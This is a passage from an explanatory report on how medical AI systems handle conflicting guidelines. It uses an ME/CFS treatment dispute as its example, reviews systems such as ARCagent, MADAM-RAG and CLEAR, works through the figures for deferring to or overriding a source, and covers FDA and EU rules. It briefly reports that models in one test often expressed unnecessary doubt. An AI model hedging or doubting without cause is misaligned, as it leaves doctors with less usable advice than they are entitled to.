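|---|---|---|
| Single answer | NICE does not support CBT as a primary treatment for ME/CFS. | The doctor doesn't learn about IQWiG's finding. |
| Both positions with reasons | NICE does not support CBT as a primary treatment. IQWiG found a short-term benefit. They appraised the same trial differently. | The doctor has to judge which appraisal is better. |
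| Abstention | Guidelines disagree, so no recommendation is available. | The doctor still has to decide and has little to go on. |

The second answer is the most useful here, mainly because it explains why the sources disagree. A doctor who knows that both organizations relied on PACE can look up the criticisms of that trial, and won't assume that they based their positions on different evidence.

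Presenting both positions can mislead when one has little support. After the CDC revised its page on vaccines and autism, a system that gave each official position equal space would have devoted half its answer to a claim that decades of research contradict. A system therefore has to weigh the evidence before deciding how much space to give each position. Abstaining makes more sense when the evidence is too poor to favour any option and a doctor can safely wait or consult a specialist.

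ARCagent gives answers of the second type by using a prewritten registry of four disputes. If a question contains a phrase linked to one of them, the software checks which position each retrieved passage supports. When the passages disagree, it adds an instruction to the prompt to report both positions and attribute them. If the question matches none of the four, the software lowers the ranking of passages marked as disputed, to keep irrelevant controversies out of the answer. If a doctor asked about a listed dispute in unexpected words, the software could therefore lower the ranking of relevant passages. The registry also doesn't help with unlisted disputes.

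On questions about conflicts between guidelines, ARCagent's answers covered 92.5% of the expected points, according to an automated judge. Grok-4.20, the model it runs on, covered 87.6% without retrieval, and a simpler version of ARCagent with retrieval covered 86.2%. The evidence that ARCagent gives better answers overall is weaker, because three medical graduate students who rated a sample of answers gave Grok 94.1% and ARCagent 93.6%.

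The paper also understates how well Grok did on its own. Chen writes that Grok treated graded exercise therapy, another disputed treatment for ME/CFS, as an established approach and did not mention that NICE prohibits it. But the answer printed in the paper says the therapy is not recommended and cites NICE's advice against it, though it leaves out IQWiG's dissent.

### Tests of conflict-aware systems

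The right way to handle a conflict between sources depends on its cause. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 general questions with their search results and had annotators classify any disagreement. The model was supposed to prefer the newest source if the conflict came from outdated information, summarise both sides neutrally if experts or studies disagreed, and ignore a source if it was wrong.

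With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded suitably to only 36.2% of the questions on which opinions or research findings conflicted. When prompted to classify the conflict before answering, it responded suitably to 73.3%. On questions without any conflict, the extra step slightly reduced suitable answers, from 78.4% to 74.7%, or by about six of 161 questions. The most common mistake on these questions was expressing unnecessary doubt.

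Even the best model identified the type of conflict correctly only 65.3% of the time. In medicine, a model that mistook a scientific dispute for outdated information would follow the newest study, however weak it was. The test also provides little evidence about false sources, because the annotators found only five cases of misinformation.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tests a more elaborate design called MADAM-RAG. It gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. Another copy summarises the answers, and the first copies can then revise their own, for up to three rounds. This keeps a single correct document from being overlooked among several others.

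MADAM-RAG raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 27.3% to 43.1% on general questions with planted misinformation. Accuracy rose only from 32.6% to 34.4% on a harder set that combined misinformation, irrelevant documents and questions with several valid answers. Adding more false documents lowered every method's accuracy, but MADAM-RAG remained the most accurate. A medical version would also need to group documents by their underlying evidence. Otherwise, if three guidelines repeated one mistake, three copies of the model would generate arguments for it.

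A system that can't resolve a conflict could decline to answer, but a model's confidence is a poor guide to when it should. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six small open-weight models on the *HealthContradict* questions and web pages. Given only a wrong page, the models were right 42.5% of the time on average. Their confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

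The team therefore trained a detector to estimate *r*, the probability that a model was confidently wrong. They ranked the answers by

score = 0.5 × confidence − 0.5 × *r*,

and had the models answer only the questions with the highest scores. When the models answered roughly a quarter of the questions, this ranking made them 33.4 points more accurate than ranking by confidence alone if they had only a wrong page. If they had both pages, with the wrong one first, the gain was 14.4 points.

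Real systems would probably gain less. The team trained a separate detector for each arrangement of pages, but in practice it isn't known whether a retrieved page is wrong. A detector trained on other arrangements did no better than chance with wrong pages. The 920 test cases also cover only 81 questions. Unless the team kept all the cases for a question together when they split the data, a detector could have learned which questions the models tend to get wrong.

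### When a model should depart from its source

The methods so far compare documents with one another. What a model learned in training can also conflict with its source. The developer has to decide whether the model should then follow the source without comment, follow it but flag the conflict, or answer from its training instead.

There are good reasons for a model to defer to guidelines. A guideline has a named issuer that can explain and correct it, whereas nobody can say exactly where a model's own opinion came from. Deference also makes two patients with the same condition more likely to get the same advice. If the advice turns out to be wrong, a hospital can trace the mistake to a document and find the other patients it affected.

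Deferring to the source also works better in the earlier example of 1,000 questions. Only the source is right on 130 of them and only the model on 30, so always overriding the source would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%.

Flagging every disagreement would expose the 30 errors that the model could have corrected, but would also raise 130 false alarms. If the questions were yes-or-no, the 70 that both get wrong would not be flagged, because the model and the source would give the same answer. Unflagged answers would therefore be right only slightly more often than the source's answers overall, at 91.7% (770 of 840) compared with 90%.

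Whether flags help depends on what doctors do with them. If a doctor chooses correctly between the source and the model in a share *h* of the 160 flagged cases, the number of right answers is

770 + 160 × *h*.

This exceeds the 900 from simple deference only if *h* is above 81%. A doctor who chose correctly 90% of the time would raise accuracy to 91.4%, but one who was right 70% of the time would lower it to 88.2%. A flag should therefore come with the evidence for each side, since a warning alone doesn't help the doctor choose.

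Panels drop or weaken recommendations based on expert opinion more often than those backed by several trials. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that opinion-based advice is wrong more often. The table shows how a less accurate source changes the results if the example's other assumptions stay the same. The model alone is still right on about 86% of the questions the source gets right and 30% of those the source gets wrong.

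| Source's accuracy | Only source right | Only model right | Both wrong | Flags that expose a source error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 137 | 15 | 35 | 10% |
| 90% | 130 | 30 | 70 | 19% |
| 70% | 101 | 90 | 210 | 47% |
| 60% | 87 | 120 | 280 | 58% |

Overriding is the better policy when the source's accuracy is below about 68%. A developer could therefore have the system defer silently to recommendations backed by several good trials and flag disagreements only when the evidence is weaker. But the model may have learned the same expert opinion from its training data. If it were right on only 10% of the questions the source gets wrong, overriding would be better only if the source's accuracy were below 41%. The number of hidden errors also grows as the source gets worse, and flags don't reveal them.

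*CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) cites an analysis in which models' own knowledge conflicted with retrieved evidence in 19.2% of cases. The evidence was right in 52.6% of these conflicts and the model in 47.4%, a split close to the 70% row of the table. At these rates, always following the evidence would raise accuracy by only about one percentage point over always ignoring it.

Their system, also called CLEAR, has a model answer each question separately from memory, from a fixed collection and from a web search. If the web search answer disagrees with the other two, it can override them only if the new evidence addresses the question directly, comes from a credible source, explicitly supports the new conclusion and explains why the old one is less appropriate. A second check looks for outdated answers that the system has kept despite good new evidence. Requiring this evidence preserves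 much of the case for deference, because anyone reviewing an override can see the document behind it.

On 655 specialist exam questions, CLEAR raised the accuracy of o3-mini from 84.1% to 85.0%, a difference of six questions. The smaller Qwen-3.5 9B improved by about seven points over its best baseline, but the web searches ran through GPT-4o, which may account for some of the gain. On a set of difficult health conversations, CLEAR lowered o3-mini's score from 0.33 to 0.24 and raised Qwen's from 0.32 to 0.34. None of these tests shows whether CLEAR overrides mistaken guidelines, because exam answers generally follow accepted practice.

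### What regulators ask systems to show

In the United States, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Among other conditions, the software must let health professionals review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers does not qualify.

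In the FDA presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) summarise what the agency recommends that developers disclose. The list includes the data the software relies on, the results of clinical validation, and plain-language background on the underlying sources. The output should also give relevant patient information and "other knowns/unknowns". A dispute between guidelines would fit under "unknowns", but no item specifically covers such disputes. The agency also warns against information overload, so listing every minor disagreement would go against its advice.

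The guidance does give developers a reason to show more than one option. The FDA interprets the exemption as covering software that offers doctors a list of options. It does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A developer might struggle to argue that only one option is appropriate if NICE and IQWiG disagree about it.

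In other ways the guidance favours deference to established sources. Its examples of "well-understood and accepted sources" include peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines and reference information from government agencies. The 2005 advice on stockings would have qualified. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency does not address tools that rely on emerging evidence. A system that overrode a guideline because of a new trial could therefore have a less certain legal position than one that repeated the guideline's mistake.

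The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI systems as high-risk if they are medical devices that need an outside assessment, but its requirements for these devices do not apply yet. Article 13 requires instructions that explain a system's capabilities, accuracy and limitations and help users interpret its output. Article 14 requires developers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Neither article specifically requires a system to show when the sources for an answer disagree. A developer might try to comply by stating in the instructions that guidelines sometimes conflict, but that would not tell a doctor when they conflict about a particular patient's care.
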